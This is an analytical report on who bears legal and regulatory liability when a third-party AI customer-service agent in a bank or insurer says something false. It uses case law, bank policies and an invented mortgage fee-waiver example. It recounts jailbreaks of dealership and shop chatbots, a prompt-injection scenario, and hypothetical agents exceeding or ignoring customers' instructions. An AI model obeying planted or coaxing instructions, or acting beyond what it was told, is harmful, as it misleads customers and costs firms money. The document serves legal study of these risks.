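# Who answers for a third-party AI agent in a regulated firm

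## The parties to a bought-in AI agent and what it means to answer for it

An AI agent is software built on a language model that converses with customers and can take actions such as issuing a refund or freezing a card. Banks, insurers, brokers and airlines now use AI agents on their websites, apps and phone lines. Many of them buy the AI agent from a specialist company, which rents the language model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The customer sees only the name of the bank or airline. If the AI agent states something false, several companies will have contributed to that statement, and it is not obvious which of them must pay for it or explain it to a regulator.

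The *deploying firm* is the regulated institution that offers the AI agent to its customers under its own name. The *integrator* builds the AI agent from a model, instructions, data and tools, and sells it to the deploying firm. The *model provider* trains the underlying model and supplies access to it. "Supplier" means the integrator or the model provider, where the difference does not matter. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a similar market, in which companies that offer AI agents largely get their models from outside. A deploying firm may well have a contract with the integrator but not with the model provider, in which case the model provider is an *nth party*, a supplier's supplier.

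The word "agent" has an older meaning in law, a person or company that acts on another's behalf and can bind them. This report uses "legal agent" for that meaning. Software does not become a legal agent because its seller calls it an agent. It also has no legal personality and owns nothing, so it cannot pay anyone, and whoever answers for it will be a company or a human being.

### How an AI agent is put together

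A language model alone has no reliable information about a particular bank's current fees. The integrator adds other layers around it, and no single company controls them all.

In Germany, for example, the insurer Swiss Life's hotline is answered by an AI agent from Parloa, a Berlin integrator, according to Parloa's *How Swiss Life’s intelligent phone agent paves the way for customers*. Employees of the deploying firm first write down the agent's role, instructions, tools and boundaries in ordinary language, according to OpenAI's *Parloa builds service agents customers want to talk to* (2026). During a call, Parloa's software sends that configuration and the conversation so far to an OpenAI model. The model generates a reply, or the system looks up a document or triggers a tool that connects to the deploying firm's own systems.

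| Layer | What it does | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Generates the words and selects the next step | The model provider trains it; the integrator usually chooses it and decides when to change it |
| Standing instructions | Set the role, policies, tone and limits for every conversation | The deploying firm supplies the content; the integrator turns it into a working prompt |
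| Retrieved documents | Add passages from fee schedules, policies and help pages to the model's input | The deploying firm owns and updates them; the integrator runs the search |
| Tools and permissions | Let the AI agent read an account or change something in it | The deploying firm grants access; the integrator builds the connection |
| Filters | Check customers' messages and the AI agent's replies | Mostly the integrator, sometimes with filters from a model provider or cloud company |
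| Human escalation | Hands the conversation to an employee | The deploying firm staffs it and agrees the triggers with the integrator |

The usual arrangement varies a good deal, starting with the model. *Constellation of models*, by Sierra, another large integrator, describes AI agents that run on more than 15 models at once. Sierra's software picks a model for each task and moves to an equivalent one when a provider's service degrades. The deploying firm does not have to choose, which is a selling point, but a bank that wants to know whose model produced a particular sentence may have to ask the integrator for the records.

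Integrators test the models they choose. Gradient Labs, a London company that sells AI agents to banks, measured whether models followed a banking procedure correctly from start to finish. OpenAI's *Gradient Labs gives every bank customer an AI account manager* (2026) reports that the best model scored 97% in an early round and the next provider's model scored 88%. The best model therefore departed from the procedure in about three in a hundred test runs, before any filter could catch the error.

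Sierra and its clients both shape an agent's standing instructions. The clients define the policies, guardrails and tone, and Sierra translates them into a working system. How strictly the system follows each policy is a design decision. In *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents*, Sierra gives up on "perfect adherence" and aims for bounded error rates, with different tolerances for different instructions. It wants maximum adherence to instructions that guard against illegal activity and prompt injection (text planted by an outsider that an AI agent wrongly treats as an instruction), and high adherence to sensitive policies. For standard operating procedures it accepts a medium tolerance, so that the agent can keep to the spirit of a rule without pestering a frustrated customer for an order number. That tolerance is sensible for order numbers, but somebody has to decide whether a rule about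 mortgage fees is a sensitive policy or a standard procedure. The deploying firm knows more about the fees, while the integrator knows more about the software.

The risk from an AI agent's tools depends mainly on how much they let it change. Gradient Labs points out in its buyer's guide for banks that broad write access to a bank's core systems carries a different risk from reading a balance and drafting a reply for an employee to approve. The deploying firm can also use conventional code, rather than the model, to control some steps. Parloa, for example, lets its clients fix the order of critical operations this way. Sometimes yet another company supplies the tool. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026) describes an integration with Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, that lets an AI agent ask a customer mid-conversation for permission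 to connect an account.

Filters are often separate models. Sierra runs what it calls supervisors, which screen incoming messages for attacks, audit each reply and action, and can block a reply, call in a human or end the conversation. Gradient Labs runs more than 15 such checks in parallel, which look for financial advice, complaints, signs that a customer is vulnerable and attempts to get around identity checks, among other things. Other filters are generic. Parloa's listing on Microsoft Marketplace advertises OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud, with Microsoft's filters against hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A polite but false statement about a fee fits none of these categories, so someone has to build a check that compares the reply with the bank's fee policy.

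Human escalation is the layer the deploying firm most clearly controls, along with the decision about what to automate. Gradient Labs' clients choose which kinds of inquiry the AI agent handles, and typically start with low-risk ones and a small share of the traffic.

Some firms do the integration themselves. The American insurer Travelers (2026) launched a voice-based AI agent in February 2026 that takes reports of car damage. It built the system on OpenAI's models and connected it to its own claims software. Within two months Travelers had expanded the service from eight states to the whole country, and OpenAI (2026) reported that 85–90% of users complete their claim filing that way. Because Travelers is both the deploying firm and the integrator, there is one fewer possible defendant and one fewer contract.

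### SoFi and Sierra

SoFi, an American financial company with more than 13.7 million members, bought its customer-facing AI agent from Sierra. SoFi told a group of US senators that its subsidiary SoFi Bank, N.A., is a national bank supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of such banks.

Sierra's *How SoFi turned customer support from a bottleneck into a competitive advantage* describes the AI agent that handles SoFi's customer support across banking, credit cards, investing and lending. Members ask it about balances and card rewards, check the status of loan applications and get guidance on investment options. It connects directly to SoFi's internal systems. SoFi's employees can watch live conversations, inspect a trace of the AI agent's reasoning and make corrections. Three months after launch, it was handling more than 50,000 conversations a week,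 and 61% of conversations finished without a handover to staff, a measure the industry calls "containment".

These are a vendor's figures about its own product, and they don't include an error rate. Sierra says elsewhere that at scale, a hallucination rate of one in ten thousand means hallucinations happen daily. At 50,000 conversations a week, one false answer per ten thousand conversations would be about five a week. That rate is an illustration, not a measurement of SoFi's AI agent, but it suggests why even a very good system will produce disputes.

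Sierra does not name the model provider in its account of SoFi, and there may be several, given how Sierra builds its products. McKenzie (2026) worries about this situation in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, an opinion piece in American Banker, arguing that banks are becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. "No real insight" looks too strong for SoFi, whose staff can read the traces, each of which records one conversation. But the traces do not show how a provider trained the model, or what will change when the integrator replaces it.

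Like SoFi, Agibank, a Brazilian bank that serves many pensioners, uses a bought-in AI agent. The agent runs on Salesforce's platform, answers 22,500 loan inquiries a month over WhatsApp, and passes higher-risk cases to employees, according to Salesforce's *Agibank answers 22,500 loan status inquiries per month with Agentforce* (2026).

### Four meanings of "answering"

People who ask who answers for an AI agent may mean any of four things, and they often switch between them.

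For the customer, answering for an AI agent usually means **compensation**, either making good a loss or honoring a promise the agent made. The deploying firm is the obvious target because its name is on the chat window. A claim against it might rest on apparent authority (the power to bind a principal that arises when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider reasonably to believe the agent has it) or on harm caused by a wrong statement. Customers can also try to claim against a supplier they have never dealt with.

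A firm **answers separately to the regulator**, which can investigate it, order it to change its systems or fine it, even before any customer has lost money. In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published *The Mills Review*, its study of AI in retail finance. Freeths' *FCA’s Mills Review* lists the growing complexity of accountability between firms, senior managers, technology suppliers and model developers as one of the study's themes. The FCA nevertheless plans no special rulebook for AI. It found that the existing framework "remains sound", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*.

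The companies also have to settle **the loss between them**. A bank that has paid its customers may have *recourse*, meaning a claim against another party that contributed to the loss. Whether it recovers anything depends heavily on its contract with the integrator, and in particular on any *liability cap*, a term that limits what one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees. Gabison and Xian explain that this is hard to settle because suppliers cannot foresee how customers will use an AI agent and do not want to carry a risk they cannot quantify, while users may be unable to detect or fix a defect. They conclude that the companies should divide the risk by contract, but that legislators and courts first have to make clear who is liable to begin with. Until that is clear, the companies do not know what risk they are dividing.

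Finally, a named person may carry **personal responsibility**. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individual executives responsible for areas of a financial firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in an executive's area, the regulator can hold that executive personally liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An executive who did take reasonable steps has a defense even when the firm has none. The FCA's David Geale told a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

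It is still unclear what counts as reasonable for a system that an outside company built and may change from month to month. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, the level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted its warning about dependence on suppliers. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, argues that the paper does little to clarify what the regulator expects on personal accountability. Parliament has also been considering a bill that would remove the regime's more prescriptive requirements. The bill had reached committee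 stage in the House of Lords when Simmons & Simmons published its *SMCR+ View* (2026) in July.

Different parties may have to answer for the same event under these headings. Suppose an insurer's AI agent gives policyholders the wrong deadline for filing claims because an update by the integrator brought back an old document. The insurer might pay the late claims and then recover the money from the integrator under their contract. The regulator might still fine the insurer for letting the update go live unchecked. The executive in charge of claims might face a separate case if she had approved the update without a check, but might not if she had ordered a check and had good reason to think it was done. If every policyholder happened to file on time, nobody would be owed compensation, but the regulator could still ask how the agent came to give the wrong deadline.

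### The mortgage example

The following invented case has simple enough numbers to test one legal ground after another.

A bank offers its mortgage customers an AI agent under the bank's own name. An integrator built the agent, which runs on a model provider's model. The bank charges $1,200 when a customer repays a mortgage early, but the agent tells 500 customers that the bank will waive this fee, contrary to the bank's policy.

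Of those 500 customers, 300 rely on the statement and repay early. The fees on their mortgages come to $360,000. The other 200 read the same statement but do not repay early. If they had, the fees would have totaled $600,000.

In the first version of the case, no outsider interferes. The false statement comes from somewhere in the layers that the bank, the integrator and the model provider control.

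In the second version, the AI agent makes the statement about the waiver because an outsider has planted text that it wrongly treats as an instruction. The bank's policy, the words the customers see, the 300 repayments and the $360,000 are unchanged.

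## When an AI agent's promise binds the firm

The 300 customers who repaid their mortgages early want the bank to waive the fee, as its AI agent said it would. Their simplest argument is that the bank made a promise and has to keep it. They would not need to prove that anyone was careless, only that the AI agent's words count as the bank's. If a branch employee had promised the waiver, a court would settle that question under agency law. Agency law fits software badly, but its tests are a useful place to start.

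### Actual and apparent authority

American courts often take their agency law from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. The American Law Institute, a group of judges, academics and practicing lawyers, published this summary of the case law in 2006. It is not a statute, so courts can depart from it.

Under Section 2.01, a legal agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act that way, and her belief fits what the principal has communicated to her. An employee whose manager lets her waive fees of up to $500 has actual authority to waive a $300 fee but not a $1,200 fee.

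Under section 2.03, an employee has apparent authority if the customer reasonably believes that the employee has authority to act for the bank, and that belief is traceable to the bank's own "manifestations", meaning its words or conduct. The bank makes a manifestation when it gives the employee the title of mortgage adviser and sends customers to her with questions about fees. A customer who has never heard of the $500 limit could then hold the bank to a $1,200 waiver. But the employee cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. A stranger in the lobby who offers to waive the fee does not bind the bank unless the bank did something to make the stranger look like staff.

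If the AI agent were a person, it would lack actual authority to waive the fee, because the bank's policy is to charge it. But the customer would have a good case for apparent authority. The bank offered the AI agent under its own name and invited mortgage customers to ask it questions. Banks sometimes waive fees, and $1,200 is not an absurd amount to waive.

### Why software is not a legal agent

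Under section 1.04 of the Restatement, only a person can be a principal or a legal agent. "Person" covers individuals, organizations, governments and any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The official commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as for any other malfunctioning instrument.

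The rest of agency law would be hard to apply to software. Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed the firm wanted, and it is not obvious how that test works for a language model. A human who exceeds her authority may also have to compensate the customer herself, and an AI agent lacks that reason to be careful.

Some writers would still apply apparent authority. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that courts should treat chatbots as apparent agents, because the firm chooses to deploy them and can monitor them, while the customer cannot tell an authorized promise from an unauthorized one. She thinks this requires neither legal personality for AI nor any extension of agency law. The second claim is doubtful. Section 2.03 covers an "agent or other actor", which can include people who are not legal agents, such as a former employee who still has a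 company badge. But reading "actor" to include a computer program would fit poorly with the commentary to section 1.04.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, resist the analogy. They treat agency law as a list of problems to solve, such as how to set limits on authority, and look to software engineering for many of the solutions. An AI agent can act on other systems only through the interfaces those systems expose, so a bank can build an interface that blocks unauthorized fee waivers. This is a sound way to stop the AI agent from changing the account, but the agent can still tell the customer that the fee has been waived.

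Customers can win without the analogy between an AI agent and an employee. If the AI agent is an instrument, its messages are the bank's messages, as a printed letter would be. A court can then apply ordinary contract law and ask what a reasonable customer would have thought the bank was promising. If anything, this is harder on the bank, because it can argue that an employee exceeded her authority, but it would be odd to argue that an instrument did.

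### The electronic-agent statutes

American states reached a similar result through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a human reviewing each step. An AI agent that answers customers unsupervised fits this definition. An electronic agent is not an agent in the legal sense. In their comments, the drafters call it a tool and say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw programs that would act autonomously, not just automatically, and left courts free to interpret the definition to include them.

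Section 14 of UETA contains the main rules on automated contracts. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it or looked at the terms. An individual and an electronic agent can also form one, including when the individual freely does something, such as clicking "buy", that she knows or has reason to know will cause the program to complete the transaction. The bank therefore cannot escape a contract merely because no employee saw the conversation.

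Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and it does not turn every sentence an AI agent produces into an offer. Section 10 adds some protection against mistakes, but only for individuals. A customer who types 100 when she means 10 can undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to correct the error and she acts promptly. A firm whose own program makes the mistake has to rely on the general law of mistake.

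Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, no one can deny legal effect to a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent took part in forming it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when a program's action is attributable to a company, so a court has to rely on state law and the idea of the program as an instrument.

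### Bockhorst and Quoine

Courts ruled on commitments issued by computer long before language models existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver's car insurance had lapsed for nonpayment. He paid the premium only after an accident in which someone else died. State Farm's computer then reinstated the policy and backdated it to before the accident. The insurer argued that a computer's error should not bind it, but the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held State Farm to the policy. The court traced the reinstatement to errors and oversights by the insurer's own staff, and reasoned that a computer follows the information and directions its programmers supply.

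I doubt a bank could escape its AI agent's promise by distinguishing the agent from State Farm's computer. The bank could point out that a language model does not carry out directions line by line, and that no programmer wrote the sentence about the mortgage fee. But the bank chose to let the system talk to customers, knowing that its output varies, and the Restatement's commentary covers unanticipated malfunctions in any case.

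*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, deals with mistake. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that B2C2's director had written. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and the exchange began forced sales for two customers whose positions looked short of collateral. The director had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether in B2C2's software, for the rare case in which the market showed too few orders. The trades went through at that price, about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

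Quoine argued that the trades were void because the other side had made a mistake that B2C2 knew about. But no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he had foreseen that someone might trade at such a price only by mistake, and had meant to exploit it. He had not, so the contracts stood and Quoine was in breach. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that such a trader would have recognised a mistake.

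The majority's approach suited deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. It is much harder to apply to an AI agent, because nobody at the bank or the integrator set the price or wrote the promise. But when the agent is chatting with a human customer, the court can ask what she knew when she read the message, which is a more familiar question than the one the Singapore judges faced.

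### The one-dollar Chevrolet and the 80% discount

The best-known promises by language models never reached a court. In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology executive, found a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. Bakke published the conversation, and the dealership took the chatbot down. It did not sell him the Tahoe, and nobody sued. The dealership had bought the chatbot from Fullpath, which supplies software to car dealers, so this was also an early dispute about a third-party AI system.

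The other episode comes from a February 2026 Reddit post about a small UK business. As Hinojosa recounts it, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The checkout system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments field. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was not valid. The post is anonymous and gives only one side of the story, but it shows the limit of the engineering approach. The checkout correctly rejected the discount, and a dispute still followed because of what the chatbot had written.

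Some firms honor an AI agent's mistaken promises without going to court. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who did so when the AI tools running his company's sales and customer service misquoted prices to customers. This is often cheaper than a lawsuit, which may be one reason there are so few judgments.

As of 2026, no American or British court appears to have decided whether a language model's unauthorized promise to a customer created a contract. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages over its chatbot's answer, but for negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. The strongest authorities on binding promises therefore concern older software, and the arguments that follow are predictions.

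### What can defeat the promise

**Disclaimers.** A firm can shape what its customers reasonably believe, so a clear warning weakens a customer's claim, depending on its wording and position. A customer who reads "AI can make mistakes" learns that some answers may be wrong, but not which ones or whom to ask. "Only our mortgage team can change a fee, and will confirm it in writing" is much stronger, especially if it appears in the chat when the customer asks about fees. American courts are wary of terms that customers are unlikely to see. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce website terms that the operator had announced in small gray print. Hinojosa would go further and give boilerplate disclaimers no effect, because the firm presents the chatbot as its official channel. That seems too strict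 for a prominent, specific warning but right for a general one, since a bank that invites customers to ask about fees can hardly expect them to ignore the answers.

**Mistaken terms.** A customer who knows that an offer contains an obvious mistake cannot hold the seller to it. In *Chwee Kin Keong v. Digilandmall*, another Singapore case, a website listed S$3,854 laser printers for S$66. Six buyers ordered 1,606 of them, many in the middle of the night, and the courts refused to enforce the sales because the buyers knew the price was an error. Smaller errors can also excuse the seller. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper's mistake led a car dealer to advertise a used Jaguar for $25,995, $12,000 below the intended price. The Supreme Court of California held that the advertisement was an offer and that the buyer had accepted it. But it let the dealer cancel the contract, even though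 the buyer didn't know about the error, because the dealer had acted in good faith and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable.

*Donovan* is useful for a firm whose supplier made the mistake, since the error in that case began with the newspaper. But the case concerned one bad advertisement, whereas an AI agent is a system that the firm leaves running. A bank that had seen its agent invent waivers before and had done nothing would find it harder to get relief from a court.

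Bakke and the British customer both pushed a chatbot into making a promise. Bakke had dictated the phrase "legally binding offer" himself, so he could not reasonably have taken it as the dealership's view. The British customer's case is closer, because people haggle with shops and a shop that lets a chatbot negotiate takes some risk. But after pressing the chatbot for an hour and then having the code rejected at checkout, the customer should have known that something was wrong. The 2024 model law on automated contracting, from the United Nations' trade-law commission, would bar a party from relying on a system's action if the other side could not reasonably have expected that action and the party knew or should have known this. The rule binds parties only where a legislature has adopted it.

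**Lack of consideration.** Under the common law, a promise is normally enforceable only if the other side gives something in return, known as consideration. An online buyer does this by paying, but a customer promised a fee waiver already owes the fee under an existing contract and may be offering nothing new, so the waiver may be unenforceable.

**Writing requirements.** Loan agreements often say that only a signed document can change them. In *Rock Advertising v. MWB* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that such clauses are generally effective. American courts are more willing to find that a party has waived the clause by its conduct. Many American states also require a signed writing for larger bank loans. In Texas the threshold is $50,000. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a chat log can count as a writing, and an electronic symbol or process can count as a signature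 if someone adopts it intending to sign. Whether the bank's name at the top of a chat window meets that test is debatable.

**Estoppel** favors the customer and can make a promise enforceable even without consideration. Under section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a promise binds if the firm should reasonably have expected the customer to act on it, the customer did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. A court may limit the remedy to what justice requires. Promissory estoppel is narrower in English law, where it is mostly a defense, so it helps a customer who has not yet paid the fee more than one who has paid it and wants it back.

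### The fee waiver

The customers in the mortgage example are in a better position than Bakke. They asked an ordinary question and got a plausible answer. Nobody coaxed the AI agent, and nothing about a $1,200 waiver should have alerted a customer to an error. If the bank gave no specific warning in the chat, a court would probably treat the statement as the bank's own.

Consideration is the hardest part. The customers could argue that they had no duty to repay early, so repaying early gave the bank something in return for the waiver. But banks charge the fee because early repayment usually costs them interest, so it is difficult to describe repayment as what the bank asked for in return. The bank would also point to any clause in the mortgage that requires changes to be signed.

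Estoppel is the safer argument for the 300, because they acted on the promise and the bank should have expected them to. Section 89 of the same Restatement also helps them, because it covers changes to an existing contract that one side has relied on. If all 300 succeed, the bank gives up $360,000 in fees.

The bank could still contest individual customers' claims. Suppose 60 of the 300 had already sold their homes and had to repay regardless of what the AI agent told them. Their estoppel claims would probably fail because the promise did not cause them to repay. That would reduce the total by $72,000, to $288,000. A court that found a contract would not make this distinction, since a contract doesn't depend on whether the customer would have acted anyway.

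The other 200 customers have no claim yet. If the AI agent's statement was an offer, they have not accepted it, and if it was only a promise, they have not relied on it. But the bank remains at risk until it corrects the statement, even if it switches off the AI agent, because a customer who read about the waiver last week can still reasonably believe it. If all 200 repaid before hearing otherwise, the possible loss would rise by $240,000 to $600,000. A clear message to each of them would remove most of that risk.

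In the second version of the case, prompt injection causes the statement. Innocent customers have the same reasons to believe it, so their claim on the promise should not change.

### When the customer brings the AI agent

Customers have begun to use their own AI agents to deal with shops and banks. This raises the reverse question of whose act it is when a customer's agent logs in, buys something or moves money.

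The leading case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can log into a user's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and its Californian equivalent (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). It alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

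On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order within days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit set the order aside on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the issue as one of first impression, meaning no earlier decision had settled it.

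The appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. On the evidence before it, users reached Amazon through their own computers with help from Perplexity's assistant. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," the judges wrote, as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

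The decision is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. They added in a footnote that Amazon remained free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that a software company that does more of the work itself might still become the one who acts, though how much more is undefined.

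Banks soon used both blocks and terms. *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (Faridi, 2026) reported the bank's announcement, and *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) described similar steps by two rivals. Some banks were detecting and deleting AI agents already inside customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026). The new terms followed, and *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article for the Swedish business site Realtid, sets them out.

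| Bank | Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | Announces that it will keep outside AI agents out of customer accounts until its own protective tools are ready |
| Bank of America | October 14 | Limits AI agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments they authorize |
| Citi | By October 19 | Bars outside AI agents from logging in or making transactions; certain providers can still get read-only data |
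| JPMorgan Chase | October 27 | New terms: a customer who lets in an outside AI agent bears all losses, even from unintended actions |
| Citi | Mid-November | New terms: the customer bears the loss even if the AI tool leaks credentials or a hacker takes it over |
| Wells Fargo | November 24 | New terms: the bank treats an AI agent's instructions as the customer's own |

Wells Fargo's terms are the most detailed. The bank accepts no duty to check what the customer has authorized the AI agent to do, and the customer is responsible even for actions that go beyond the instructions. A customer who withdraws the AI agent's permission must keep evidence of the withdrawal and produce it on request, and stays responsible until the bank has been told. A spokesperson explained that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot see it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant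 at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she ordered the AI agent to stop but it continued.

The banks also have a commercial reason for caution. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could move idle cash from checking accounts paying 0.1% on average into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined annual earnings. Their worries about liability may still be sincere, but the potential loss gives them little reason to find a quick solution.

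Citi's new terms do not apply to the bank's own AI agents, according to Colliander. Wells Fargo treats an AI agent's mistakes as the mistakes of the customer who chose to use it, even when the agent ignored the customer's instructions. A mortgage customer could argue that the same reasoning makes a bank responsible for the mistakes of the AI agent on its website.

### The argument over Regulation E

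A bank's terms cannot remove protections that Congress has given consumers, and both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan's terms apply only as far as the law allows. The most important protection is Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumer accounts. It usually limits a customer's loss from an "unauthorized" transfer to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days. The limit rises if she waits longer.

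A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave someone the means of access to the account, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this exception even to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

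Suppose a customer tells her AI agent to move $2,000 to a savings account and it sends $20,000 to a stranger. The bank would argue that she bears the loss because she gave the agent her password, just as she would if she had given it to a family member. If the agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit thought in a different context, the bank can argue that no other person started the transfer, so it was hers. Her best reply may be that she never intended this transfer and that the rule was written for people, whose limits a customer can judge, not for software that can misread a goal. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, has said that consumers approve goals and not every click. According to Colliander, neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer has given access.

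Once the customer has told the bank that the AI agent may no longer act for her, any transfers the agent makes should count as unauthorized, and the limits on her loss apply. This explains why Wells Fargo's terms cover the withdrawal of permission in such detail. The demand for evidence may be open to challenge, however. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, the bank must prove in court that a transfer was authorized, and consumers cannot waive their rights under the Act.

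Citi's term on hacking looks even weaker. The customer did not give access to a criminal who steals a password from an AI company, and the commentary to Regulation E treats transfers by a person who obtained access through fraud or robbery as unauthorized. Companies with business accounts cannot make these arguments, because Regulation E protects only consumers. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bank's new section also covers business banking.

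Evidence will be a problem in any of these disputes. A bank may see what an AI shopping agent spent but not what the shopper had authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The article covers a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company that large banks own, where speakers discussed how banks could verify what a customer had delegated to software.

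Regulators have said little in public. The Federal Reserve declined to comment on the October blocks, although regulators privately welcomed them, according to Albu. Officials also thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorize autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. They may be less sympathetic to the liability policies for AI agents that banks introduced afterward. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether these policies were unfair. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

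## When an AI agent's wrong answer makes the firm liable

If the mortgage customers cannot prove a binding promise, perhaps because their loan agreement allows only signed changes, they can still argue that the bank carelessly told them something false and that they lost money by believing it. This claim, negligent misrepresentation, is a tort (a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract), so the customers need neither consideration nor a signature. But they must show carelessness, and they will usually recover less than they would for a broken promise.

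### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case began on November 11, 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that contradicted it, stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

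Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming it afterward. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction on November 17. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the parties could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for claims of up to C$5,000, as AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided the case on written submissions. He took his test from *Queen v. Cognos*, a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada about an employer that had misled a job applicant. The claimant has to prove five things:

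1. The firm owed the claimant a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The firm's statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
3. The firm made the statement negligently.
4. The claimant reasonably relied on it.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

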